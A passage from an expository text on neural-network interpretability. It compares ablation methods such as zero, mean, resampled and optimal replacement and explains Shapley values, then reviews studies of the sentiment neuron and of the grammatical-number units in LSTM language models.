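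Mean replacement can mislead too. Suppose a unit is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the network uses only its square. The square is always 1, so this unit also gives the network no information. But its mean is 0, a value it never takes, so mean replacement changes the square from 1 to 0. Replacing the unit's value with its value from another example leaves the square at 1.

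Replacing a unit's value with one from another example can make a useful unit look more critical than it is. Suppose a unit is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and adds 3 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one. The rest of the network adds 1, so the lead is 4. If the analyst replaces the unit with its mean of 0, the lead falls to 1 and the network still gets every review right. If the analyst uses values from other reviews instead, the lead stays at 4 except when the value comes from a review of the opposite sentiment, which happens half the time and makes the lead −2. The average lead is 1 with either method, but accuracy falls to 50% with the second.

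Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes what the unit held about the input. Spoofing inserts something misleading, such as a value that belongs to a different input or a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures what the unit contributed. To keep spoofing low, they replace the activation with whichever constant does the least damage:

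$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\, L\big(M(X;\,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the network's normal output for input $X$, $M(X;a)$ is its output with the activation set to $a$, and $L$ is a loss that measures how far apart the two outputs are. For the unit that always equals 5, the best constant is 5 and the damage is zero. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, but for a single hidden unit an analyst can try fifty values instead.

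They compared the methods on attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, a transformer, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, using the best constant gave a loss that was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 33.0% of the loss from using the mean, and 17.7% of the loss from using values from other examples. Zeroing therefore overstated importance about ninefold, and using the mean overstated it about threefold.

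Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found a smaller gap between the effects of replacing activations with zero and with their mean. They replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in OPT 1.3B, another transformer, which normally predicts the next token with 55.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 42.4% with means, 41.8% with zeros and between 26% and 30% with values from other text. Zeros and means gave similar results because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. The other text consisted of random characters, random tokens or model-generated passages, so its values were harsher replacements than values from another real example.

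For a recurrent network, it is reasonable to report the effects of replacing the unit's activation with its mean and with its value from another example. If zeroing the activation does far more damage than either replacement, the likely cause is a constant offset like the 5 above.

### One step or every step

A recurrent network uses each unit again at every step, so the analyst also has to decide when to silence it. Silencing a unit at every step tests whether the network can do the task without it, while silencing it at one step tests whether the network depends on the information the unit holds at that moment. If a unit stores a fact at step 3 and the network uses that fact at step 8, silencing the unit at step 5 erases the fact before it is used, but silencing it at step 2 or step 9 has no effect. Repeating the single-step test at each step shows when the unit matters and requires one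 run per step.

In an LSTM, the result also depends on whether the analyst replaces the unit's hidden value or its cell value. For example, suppose a cell holds 1 from the first step to the tenth, with its forget and output gates fully open and its input gate shut. If the analyst zeroes only the hidden value at step 5, the other units receive 0 from it for one step, but the cell still holds 1 and the final hidden value is tanh(1), or 0.76. If the analyst zeroes the cell value at step 5, the final hidden value is 0. A test that zeroes only the hidden value at one step can therefore miss a unit that stores something essential.

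When a unit's value is replaced at every step, the replacement values need to be chosen carefully. For a unit that counts characters since the last line break, a separate mean for each position is better than the overall mean, which is about right in the middle of a line but wrong at both ends. If the values come from another example, they should all come from the same one, in order. Drawing a new example at each step would make the unit jump in ways it normally never does, which adds spoofing.

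### Comparing with other units

Li and Subramani define necessity by comparison with a random set of components of the same number and type:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set}-\text{accuracy without the candidate}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

If normal accuracy is 90%, and it falls to 85% without the random set and 40% without the candidate, necessity is 0.5.

A candidate set's rank among random sets is more robust than its distance from their average. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares sets of neurons in a language model with random sets of equal size. A few of the random sets contained neurons on which much of the model depends, and these did so much damage that the spread kept growing as the number of sets increased. With 320 random sets, the smallest p-value a rank can give is 1/321. At the end of training, the 16 candidate sets together were clearly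 above the random average, but only 8 did more damage than any of the 320 random sets.

To test a single hidden unit, the analyst can compare the effect of ablating it with the effect of ablating each of the other units, so there is no need to sample. In a network of 300 units, a candidate whose ablation does the most damage ranks 1 in 300. However, many of the other 299 may have activations near zero, and outranking those is weak evidence that the candidate matters. *Calibrated concept profiles* describes this problem as "ablation rewards size". A fair comparison includes only units with activations about as large as the candidate's. If there are only 19 of these, the best possible rank is 1 in 20.

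When no single unit is large enough, a group can serve as the control. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds such groups by adding features in random order until the vector they remove is about as long as the one the candidate removes. Length is the square root of the sum of squares, so four units whose activations each change by 2 when silenced match a candidate whose activation changes by 4.

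Matching control units to the candidate on activation size alone is a weak control, because a unit's effect also depends on its outgoing weights. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that removing one attention head in Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with similar activations, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with similar output weights. Most of the head's apparent importance was therefore associated with the size of its output weights. Matching can also be too strict. At the final step of a recurrent network with a linear readout, units matched on both activation and readout weight contribute equally by construction, so the test can't single out any of them. Reporting the comparison at each level of matching is better than choosing one.

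Two further checks concern the procedure itself. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) includes runs that replace an activation with itself, which should leave the output unchanged. In a recurrent network, this catches saved values restored at the wrong time step or to the wrong unit. A prediction that changes under any disturbance is poor evidence about one unit. *Prune to Probe* (2026) discards cases in which random interventions change the output substantially, even if intervening on the candidate changes it much more.

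A unit can pass all of these controls because the network needs it for everything. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks by removing the parts that scored highest for one task and measuring how much accuracy fell on the others. With whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own parts lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's parts did. With individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. (Both figures are for integrated gradients, one of their two scoring methods.) On the task with sentences like the one about Mary and John, however, removing the highest-scoring neurons left accuracy unchanged, so the scores had picked out neurons that the model could do without. For a hidden unit in a recurrent language model, the equivalent check is to remove the unit and measure the loss on ordinary text as well as on the sentences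 that led to it.

### Keeping only the candidate

The sufficiency test for a recurrent network has an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, the network runs normally until just before the readout, when the analyst replaces every unit except the candidate. This tests whether the candidate holds the answer at the end. In the hard version, the analyst replaces the other units at every step. The candidate's gates then receive no useful information from them, so the candidate must compute the answer from the inputs and its own past value. A unit that only stores a result computed by other units will pass the easy version but fail the hard one.

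The choice of replacement value matters more here because the analyst replaces nearly every unit. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing the rest of a transformer was too aggressive and meant keeping more components. Zeros in irrelevant parts can push the relevant parts into states they never normally reach. Using means instead at least keeps the other units at their average values. If the network performs poorly with only the candidate intact, the analyst can restore other units in order of their scores and count how many are needed to recover most of the performance.

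### Redundancy and the Shapley value

Silencing units one at a time can miss important ones. Suppose two units always have the same activation and the output is the larger of the two. Silencing either one changes nothing, because the other supplies the same value, but silencing both destroys the output. Because either unit is sufficient on its own, an analyst who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

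Testing pairs would expose this, and a network of 300 units has 44,850 pairs. But a third copy would defeat the pairwise test, and there are about 4.5 million triples. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory in the 1950s, avoids fixing the size of the group. Imagine starting with every unit silenced and restoring them one by one in some order. Each unit gets credit for the improvement at the moment of its return, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

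$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the network's performance when only the units in $S$ are active, $R$ is one of the $n!$ orders, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that return before unit $i$.

Suppose the two identical units, A and B, both have an activation of 1, and we silence a unit by setting its activation to zero. If A is restored first, the output rises from 0 to 1, so A gets all the credit and B adds nothing. The reverse happens if B is restored first, so each unit's average credit over the two orders is one half.

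The Shapley value is the only division of credit that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the total, units with identical effects get equal credit, a unit that never changes anything gets none, and the credits for the sum of two scores are the sums of the separate credits. It does lose some information, as three toy outputs show when both units equal 1:

| Output | A alone | B alone | Both | Loss from removing A | Shapley value of A |
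|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average of A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A times B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value is one half in every row, whether the units duplicate each other, work independently or depend on each other. The loss from removing A differs across the three cases, so the two measures are best used together. Redundancy can also make a concentrated function look distributed. If ten identical units are each sufficient alone, each has a Shapley value of one tenth, and no unit looks dominant.

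*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the Shapley value to the parts of three kinds of network. The study sampled orders of the parts at random, because there are far too many to try them all, and silenced each part by setting its output to zero or leaving it out. With zeroing, the unit that always equals 5 would get a Shapley value of 5, so the choice of replacement matters here as well.

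The smallest networks tested classified handwritten digits with up to 200 hidden neurons. Some were trained with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights (L1) or on their squares (L2). In the 200-neuron networks with a penalty, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 had no effect. Without a penalty, accuracy was still 50% after the top 40 were removed. Training choices can therefore determine whether a network has dominant units. In networks of about 50 neurons trained without a penalty, the size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value.

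Dixit and colleagues also studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight "experts", which are feed-forward blocks that the model selects between for each token. One expert in the first layer stood out in arithmetic, language identification and factual recall. Removing it lowered average accuracy, normally 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven made little difference. The model normally scored about 65% on school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered that score by 14%. Removing one of the top experts lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. In a third network, which generates pictures of faces, removing the group of filters that contributed to brown hair turned the hair blond.

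The Mixtral analysis used 1,000 orders of 256 experts and took just under nine days on one A100 GPU. Dixit and colleagues did not test a recurrent network in this work. An LSTM with 300 units would need up to 300,000 evaluations for 1,000 orders, but each would take much less compute than one on Mixtral. If a unit gets a credit of 1 in half the orders and 0 in the rest, 1,000 orders give a standard error of about 0.016, which is precise enough to find a dominant unit.

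### The sentiment unit

The best-known single unit in a recurrent network tracks sentiment. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) describe it in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 hidden units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. They then ran the network over labelled reviews and trained a linear classifier on its final cell state. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the team found the unit after noticing that the classifier, trained with an L1 penalty, used surprisingly few units.

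On IMDB film reviews, the unit's final values formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that nearly all of the network's information about sentiment was in this one unit. The result was not limited to one training run, since a later version of the paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), describes a second network whose best single unit reached 92.42%.

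"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" also tested the unit by holding it at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated text. The reviews came out mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1. Some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences, which may reflect training data with over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. This is good evidence that the unit influences the text, but it consists only of printed samples, with no count of how often the method worked and no comparison with holding other units fixed.

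The accuracy figures show that the other 4,095 units add little once the sentiment unit is available, but they don't establish where the information is stored. The other units would also add little if they held a complete second copy of it, just as the second of two identical units adds nothing to the first. The L1 penalty makes such a copy harder to notice, because it encourages a classifier to ignore redundant units.

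Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this directly. Using the original network's weights, they trained classifiers on all the units, on the sentiment unit alone and on everything except the sentiment unit:

| Classifier accuracy (%) | SST (film, sentences) | MR (film, short) | CR (products) | IMDB (film, full length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
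| Without the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on SST accuracy rose slightly. On all four datasets, the other units together were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone. Shapley values show the overlap between them. If we treat the other 4,095 units as a single player on IMDB and count 50% as the accuracy with no units, the sentiment unit gets 21.0 points and the rest together get 21.3, although removing the sentiment unit lowers accuracy by only half a point.

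Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units from the same network. Most were more accurate on SST than the sentiment unit, which fell in the lower tail of the distribution. A random set of 100 has a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment unit, so its presence can't explain why most of the classifiers did better. The comparison is uneven, though, because it sets 100 units against one. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained a classifier on each unit separately, many units predicted sentiment poorly, but a few did about as well as the sentiment unit.

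The final-state readout also gave far too much weight to the last word. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every SST sentence reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used all final-state units from 91.8% to 52.2%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text still scored 89.1%. An analyst who looked only at accuracy on normal reviews would have missed this problem.

An analyst can read a review's sentiment from this one unit with good accuracy, but neither team fully tested whether the network needs the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the list of features only after the network had finished processing the review. Until then, the unit was active and could influence all the others through the gates. Their experiment shows that other parts of the final state hold sentiment information, but it does not show how that information got there.

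A direct test would hold the sentiment unit at its mean at every step while the network reads, then train a new classifier on the remaining 4,095 units. If accuracy stayed near 92%, the other units could encode sentiment without it. If accuracy fell sharply, and holding units of similar size at their means did not have the same effect, the other units' sentiment information probably came from this one. The change in next-character loss during the same run would show how much the network depends on the unit to predict text.

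## Two units that carry grammatical number in a language model

In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track grammatical number in an English language model. They silenced each of its 1,300 hidden units in turn while the model processed text, a test that the studies of the sentiment unit never ran. They found two units that the network needed when a verb was far from its subject. A year later, another team used attribution to trace the same information and found the same two units, but disagreed with Lakretz and colleagues about what each one does.

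### The network and the task

The network comes from *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018) and has two layers of 650 LSTM units. The second layer takes the first layer's hidden state as input, and a readout from the second layer scores each of 50,000 words as a candidate for the next word. The network was trained only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, with no special training in grammar.

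A present-tense English verb agrees with its subject in number, so "the boy" takes "greets" and "the boys" takes "greet". In the test, the analyst gives the network the beginning of a sentence, such as "the boy near the cars", and compares the probabilities of "greets" and "greet" as the next word. The network is right if the correct form has the higher probability, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. "Cars" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number. A network that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would give "greet" the higher probability.

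Lakretz and colleagues generated these sentences from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Other templates put adverbs, or nothing, between the subject and the verb. The templates let them switch one noun between singular and plural without changing the sentence's structure.

### Silencing each unit in turn

Lakretz and colleagues zeroed one unit at a time and reran all the tests. Accuracy on the harder sentences consistently fell to around chance only when they zeroed unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer.

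| Accuracy (%) | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | little change |

"Little change" means a fall of less than 10%. Silencing unit 776 seriously impaired performance only when the subject was plural, and silencing unit 988 did so only when the subject was singular. Lakretz and colleagues therefore called them the plural unit and the singular unit.

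Silencing a unit sometimes reduced accuracy even without an attractor. After "the boys openly and deliberately", which contains no second noun, silencing the plural unit reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 79.2%. When the verb came directly after the subject, or after one adverb or two adverbs not joined by "and", silencing any single unit made little difference.

They also tested the model on sentences from real text. Silencing the plural unit lowered accuracy on these sentences from 93.9% to 75.3%, but silencing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Real text mixes easy and hard sentences, and an analyst who tested only on real text would have found only the plural unit.

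### How the gates store the number

To find out how the two units work, Lakretz and colleagues plotted their gates and cell states, averaged over sentences of the same kind. Both units follow nearly the same sequence. For the singular unit, it goes like this:

1. At the subject, the forget gate closes, which clears whatever the cell held before.
2. If the subject is singular, the input gate opens and the cell takes in a negative value. If the subject is plural, the input gate stays nearly shut and the cell stays near zero.
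3. Between the subject and the verb, the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, so the cell keeps its value while other nouns go by.
4. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the value reaches the readout.

The plural unit does the same for plural subjects. The input gate departs slightly from this scheme by staying partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

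As a made-up example, suppose the network reads "the boy near the cars" and the singular unit's candidate value is −0.9 at "boy". If the forget gate clears the old content and the input gate is fully open, the cell becomes −0.9. At "near", the candidate is again −0.9 and the input gate is at 0.3. If the cell also keeps its old value, it becomes −0.9 + 0.3 × (−0.9) = −1.17. If it then holds this value through "the cars" and the output gate opens fully, the unit's hidden value is tanh(−1.17), or −0.82.

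A negative value can favour the singular verb because the readout weight to that verb is also negative. If a unit's value is −0.82 and its weights are −2 to "greets" and +2 to "greet", it adds 1.64 to the score for "greets" and subtracts 1.64 from the score for "greet", which puts "greets" ahead by about 3.3. In the real network, the readout weights of both units separate singular from plural verbs. The weights of two other second-layer units, which Lakretz and colleagues chose arbitrarily for comparison, do not separate them.

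Each of the two units also has positive weights to the other's input and forget gates, and each has a negative activation while storing a number. The product is negative, so a unit storing a number pushes the other's gates towards closing. This makes it less likely that both units will be active at once and send contradictory signals to the readout.

### The unit that controls the timing

The gates have to open and close at the right words, so some part of the network must track where the subject's phrase ends and the verb is due. Lakretz and colleagues looked for this part using syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises from 1 at "ten" to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". They trained a regression to predict this depth from the hidden state. Depth usually increases with position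 in a sentence, so they sampled the words to remove this correlation. The regression explained 85% of the variance on held-out sentences.

A small group of units had unusually large weights in the regression. Silencing the whole group reduced accuracy on sentences with an attractor more than silencing random groups of the same size did. The evidence was strong for sentences like "the boy near the cars" (p < 0.001) but only marginal for sentences like "the boys near the car" (p = 0.052).

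In this group, unit 1150 had a particularly clear pattern. Its activity rises from the subject to the verb, even if another verb comes in between, and drops abruptly just afterwards. Its weights to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates open and the input gates shut, which lets the number units keep their values. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates the other way, so the units can take in a new number.

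Part of this account rests only on weights and activity patterns. In the search through all 1,300 units, silencing unit 1150 alone did not cause damage comparable to silencing a number unit, so other units must be able to keep the gates at roughly the right values without it. Unit 1150 probably contributes to the timing, but it is not dominant in the same sense as units 776 and 988.

### Other units that hold number briefly

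Silencing the singular unit did not cause errors in "the boy greets", which suggested that units other than the two number units also carry number. To find out, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the subject's number from all the other units when the network reads the subject, then applied it at later words. It worked well for several words but became systematically wrong at the attractor, because the other units had switched to the attractor's number. A linear classifier trained on either number unit alone stayed accurate throughout.

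Ten of these short-range units had readout weights that separated singular from plural verbs, much like those of the two long-range units. Silencing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than silencing random groups of ten did (p < 0.01). The network thus has a backup that is good enough when no other noun comes between the subject and the verb. Lakretz and colleagues also observed informally, without giving a count, that the long-range units nearly always held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units may cause such errors.

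### Tracing the number with influence paths

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, studied the same network and many of the same sentences without silencing units one at a time. They wanted to find the route the subject's number takes through the gates and states to the verb.

Their target score $S$ is the correct verb's score minus the incorrect verb's. As a baseline, they replace the subject's word vector with the midpoint between the vectors for its singular and plural forms, such as "boy" and "boys". The midpoint matches no English word, but using it removes most of the difference in number and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

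A gradient can be divided among routes with the chain rule from calculus. Treat every gate, candidate, cell state and hidden state at every step as a node, and draw an arrow from each node to those that it directly affects. The gradient of the score with respect to the subject's vector $x$ is then a sum over all paths from $x$ to $S$:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}=\sum_{p}\ \prod_{(a\to b)\in p}\frac{\partial b}{\partial a}$$

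Each path's term is the product of the local effects along its arrows. If there are only two paths, one with local effects of 2 and 3 and the other with 1 and −4, their terms are 6 and −4, and the full gradient is their sum, 2. Lu and colleagues apply integrated gradients to each path, moving from the neutral vector to the real one, so the contributions of all the paths add up to the change in the target score.

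The path with the largest share was the same for every kind of sentence. Grammatical number enters the candidate of the first layer, passes through that layer's cell state and hidden state, and enters the candidate of the second layer. It then stays in the second layer's cell state until the verb is due, when it passes through the hidden state to the readout. While it is in the cell state, the local effect at each word equals the unit's forget gate. Over five words, a unit with a forget gate of 0.98 passes on 0.98⁵, or 90%, of its influence, while a unit with a gate of 0.5 passes on 3%, so it makes sense that attribution favours units that keep their values.

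| Sentence | Number of paths | Main path's share, singular subject | Main path's share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| The boy near the car greets | 6,946 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The boy near the car kindly greets | 41,561 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The shares are fractions of the total positive attribution. Even a share of 0.03 is over a thousand times what each path would get from an equal split among all 41,561. But it leaves 97% of the positive attribution on other paths, so the main path is dominant only when compared with any other single path. Lu and colleagues call the combined contribution of the other paths insignificant. That could be true only if their positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and the shares can't show whether they do.

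To identify the units on the main path, Lu and colleagues split its stretch through the second layer's cell state into 650 paths, one for each unit. Units 125 and 337 of that layer ranked highest. Lu and colleagues number units from zero within the layer, while Lakretz and colleagues number them from one across both layers, so these are units 776 and 988 in the latter's numbering. The text lists the two pairs in opposite orders, but the numbering allows only this match. Two very different methods, attribution and a search by ablation, therefore led to the same two units out of 650.

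### Keeping or removing the main path

Lu and colleagues also tested the main path by intervention. To remove a noun's path, they replaced the candidates in both layers at that noun with their averages over all sentences. To keep only that path, they left those candidates unchanged and replaced the other candidates and all the gates with their averages. They used averages rather than zeros because setting a gate to zero would shut it completely.

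| Average accuracy (%) | The boy near the car greets | The boy near the car kindly greets |
|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 87 | 96 |
| Only the subject's path kept | 70 | 69 |
| Subject's path removed | 51 | 55 |
| Intervening noun's path removed | 93 | 99 |

These figures average over all four combinations of singular and plural. Removing the subject's path brings accuracy close to chance, so the network depends on it. Keeping only that path preserves about half of the advantage over guessing in the first kind of sentence (20 of 37 points) and less in the second (19 of 46). Lu and colleagues call the path sufficient to maintain performance, but that is too strong, since accuracy drops by 17 to 27 points without the other paths.

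The test also makes timing the gates easier than in normal reading. All sentences of one kind share a structure, so averaging a gate's values at a given position probably preserves its usual timing. The result supports the account of where the number travels, but it doesn't show how the network would time its gates in a sentence with a new structure.

The last row of the table shows that removing the path from the intervening noun raised accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars" from 74% to 94%. The intervening noun therefore causes most of the errors in these sentences, and its number reaches the verb through the same sequence of states as the subject's. The reference accuracy of 74% is lower than the 87.2% in the ablation study, so comparisons are safest within each study.

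### Where ablation and attribution disagree

Both methods identify units 776 and 988, but the findings differ on what the units do. In the ablation study, each unit handles one grammatical number and matters only when other words separate the subject and verb. Lu and colleagues report that both units are influential for both numbers, and that they are also the only important units when the verb directly follows the subject.

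The choice of zero as the replacement value can explain much of the disagreement about number. Lu and colleagues suggest that zero activations may not represent a neutral number in a network, and the gate plots support this. The singular unit is strongly negative after a singular subject and near zero after a plural one. Setting it to zero therefore puts it in its normal state for a plural subject, which changes almost nothing when the subject is plural.

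Suppose that the unit's final hidden value is −0.8 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one, with readout weights of −2 to "greets" and +2 to "greet". The table gives the change in the right verb's lead for two replacement values:

| Subject | Normal value | Unit set to 0 | Unit set to −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | −0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 |
| Plural | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |

When unit 988's value is replaced with zero, the unit seems to matter only for singular subjects. When it is replaced with the midpoint, the unit matters equally for singular and plural subjects, because a value near zero is evidence that the subject is plural. The attribution study starts from a noun halfway between singular and plural, which is closer to the midpoint replacement. The name "singular unit" fairly describes when 988 is active, but the network can also use its inactivity.

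Networks trained on Italian provide a test of this explanation. In one of them, the most important number unit is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, so zero lies between its two normal values. Setting the unit to zero should therefore reduce accuracy for both kinds of subject. Accuracy did fall, from 98% to 95% with a singular subject and a plural attractor, and from 94% to 75% with a plural subject and a singular attractor.

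There is also evidence that the English network as a whole is not neutral when its state is zero. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, divided its scores into a part from chosen words and a part from the biases in its gates. Using only the part from the biases and the initial state, the network chose the singular verb in 98.8% of sentences like "the boy near the cars" and never chose the plural verb for "the boys near the car". Singular is therefore the default, and the network needs evidence from the subject to choose a plural verb. The plural forms in the test occurred over five times as often in the training text, so verb frequency does not explain this default. Jumelet and colleagues also got better results by starting the network from its state after a full stop than from all zeros.

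The disagreement about distance has a different explanation. In "the boy greets", the short-range units also hold the subject's number, so the network still chooses the right verb when one long-range unit is removed. Attribution examines the intact network, where the long-range unit does contribute to the score. Both results can be correct, just as one of two duplicate units can contribute half of an output even though removing it changes nothing. Small effects also don't show up in accuracy, which changes only when the wrong verb scores higher than the right one.

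The claim that no other units matter at short distances is harder to defend. Silencing the ten short-range units together reduces accuracy on short-distance sentences. Lu and colleagues base their claim on how often a unit's path gets more attribution than that of another unit chosen at random. For "the boys greet", that fraction is 0.97 for unit 776 and 0.99 for unit 988. A unit that ranked twelfth out of 650 would also score about 0.98, so these figures fit a group of a dozen important units as well as they fit two dominant ones. Each unit's share of the total attribution would be more informative.

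The studies also differ on how much attractors affect the number units. The gate plots suggest that the units ignore nouns that come after the subject. But when Lu and colleagues traced the attractor's number instead of the subject's, the path through units 776 and 988 was more negative than the paths through most other units. After "the boy near the cars", only 6% of the other units had a more negative contribution than unit 776. This is a ranking, so the effect could still be small. The attractor may only slightly weaken the correct number in these units, and the short-range units may cause most of the errors. Silencing the short-range units in sentences with attractors and counting the remaining errors would help settle this.

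### The case for a rule

A network can get agreement right without following a rule of grammar. Making the verb agree with the last noun works for most short sentences, and making it agree with the first noun works for many long ones. In every sentence of the form "the boy near the cars", the first noun is the subject, so a network could score highly on this template using either the grammatical rule or the first-noun shortcut.

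The case for a rule therefore depends on the mechanism and on other kinds of sentences. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* tested networks on grammatical but nonsensical sentences, so the networks could not rely on which subjects usually do what. Their accuracy was comparable to that of people in some difficult constructions, including 92.5% for verbs separated from their subjects by an embedded clause. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) takes this as evidence that the networks extract fairly abstract rules of syntax. But nonsense sentences still have a first noun and a last noun, so they rule out shortcuts based on meaning better than shortcuts based on position.

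Unit 1150 bears more directly on position. It tracks the main subject through to its verb in several constructions, including some with other nouns and verbs in between, and it has strong connections to the gates that store the number. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that superficial shortcuts can't entirely explain agreement in this network, and that it has learned to use sentence structure "to some extent". Lu and colleagues make a similar argument from the main path, which is the same in every construction they tested. But their sentences are short, and they expect the path's share to shrink with distance until agreement depends mostly on heuristics. In their results, the share for singular subjects falls from 0.47 to 0.07 with only a few extra words.

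Mitchell and Bowers (2020) raise an objection in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*. They retrained the same design of network on English altered in ways that no human language allows. In one version, the words after a random point in the sentence appeared in reverse order. In another, a random word appeared 23 times in a row before the sentence continued. In a third, every word after a random point was replaced with another using a fixed scrambled dictionary.

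| Training text | Agreement accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal English | 79.3% |
| End of sentence reversed | 79.3% |
| One word repeated 23 times | 73.2% |
| Vocabulary scrambled | 75.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only a few training runs for each version, a real drop of several points could easily go undetected. The results show that this design can learn agreement across strange patterns about as well as across normal ones, so its success on English is not evidence of a bias toward human-like grammar. A network trained on normal English may still have learned an English rule. Mitchell and Bowers also analysed the weights and found no single concept of number agreement that covered the full range of sentences. This is more direct evidence against one general rule, although it is compatible with a smaller mechanism that handles many constructions.

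### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

If one or two units carry number over long distances, the network should have trouble when two subjects appear before either one's verb. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tests this prediction in Italian. Agreement errors are easier to study in Italian than in English, where plural verb forms are much more frequent than singular ones because they look the same as infinitives and several other forms.

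They first checked whether Italian networks also have number units, using the published Italian network and 19 more that they trained, which differed only in their random starting weights. In each network, they ranked the units by how much damage silencing each one caused, then silenced the highest-ranked units together. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were silenced, and every network was at chance by the third. Silencing more units lowered average accuracy to about 10%, because the networks chose the singular verb almost every time. In 19 of the 20 networks, the highest-ranked unit stored number in the same way as the English units. Unlike in English, silencing a single unit never brought a network to chance, so number in the Italian networks depends on a very small group of units.

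The networks also stored grammatical gender in a few units. In sentences such as "the boy next to the woman is short", where the Italian adjective must match the gender of "boy", accuracy was close to chance after three ablations. Training LSTMs on this kind of text therefore seems to commonly produce a few specialised units, at least for features with two values.

The main experiment varied two things. The second subject came either after the first verb or before it, and it was either next to its own verb or separated from it by another noun. In English translation, the four types look like this (the second subject and its verb are in italics):

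| Type | Example | Networks' errors on the second subject's verb |
|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the *boy loves* | almost none |
| Successive, long | The son says that the *friend* next to the boy *knows* | almost none |
| Nested, short | The son that the *boy observes* avoids | many, but better than chance |
| Nested, long | The son that the *girl* next to the fathers *loves* avoids | worse than chance |

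In the last column, the two subjects differ in number. In the successive sentences, the number unit returns close to zero after "says" and then stores the number of the second subject. In the nested sentences, the second subject comes between "the son" and its verb, "avoids". The unit keeps the number of "son" until "avoids", so the network usually gets that verb right even though it is further from its subject. But the unit can't also store the number of the second subject.

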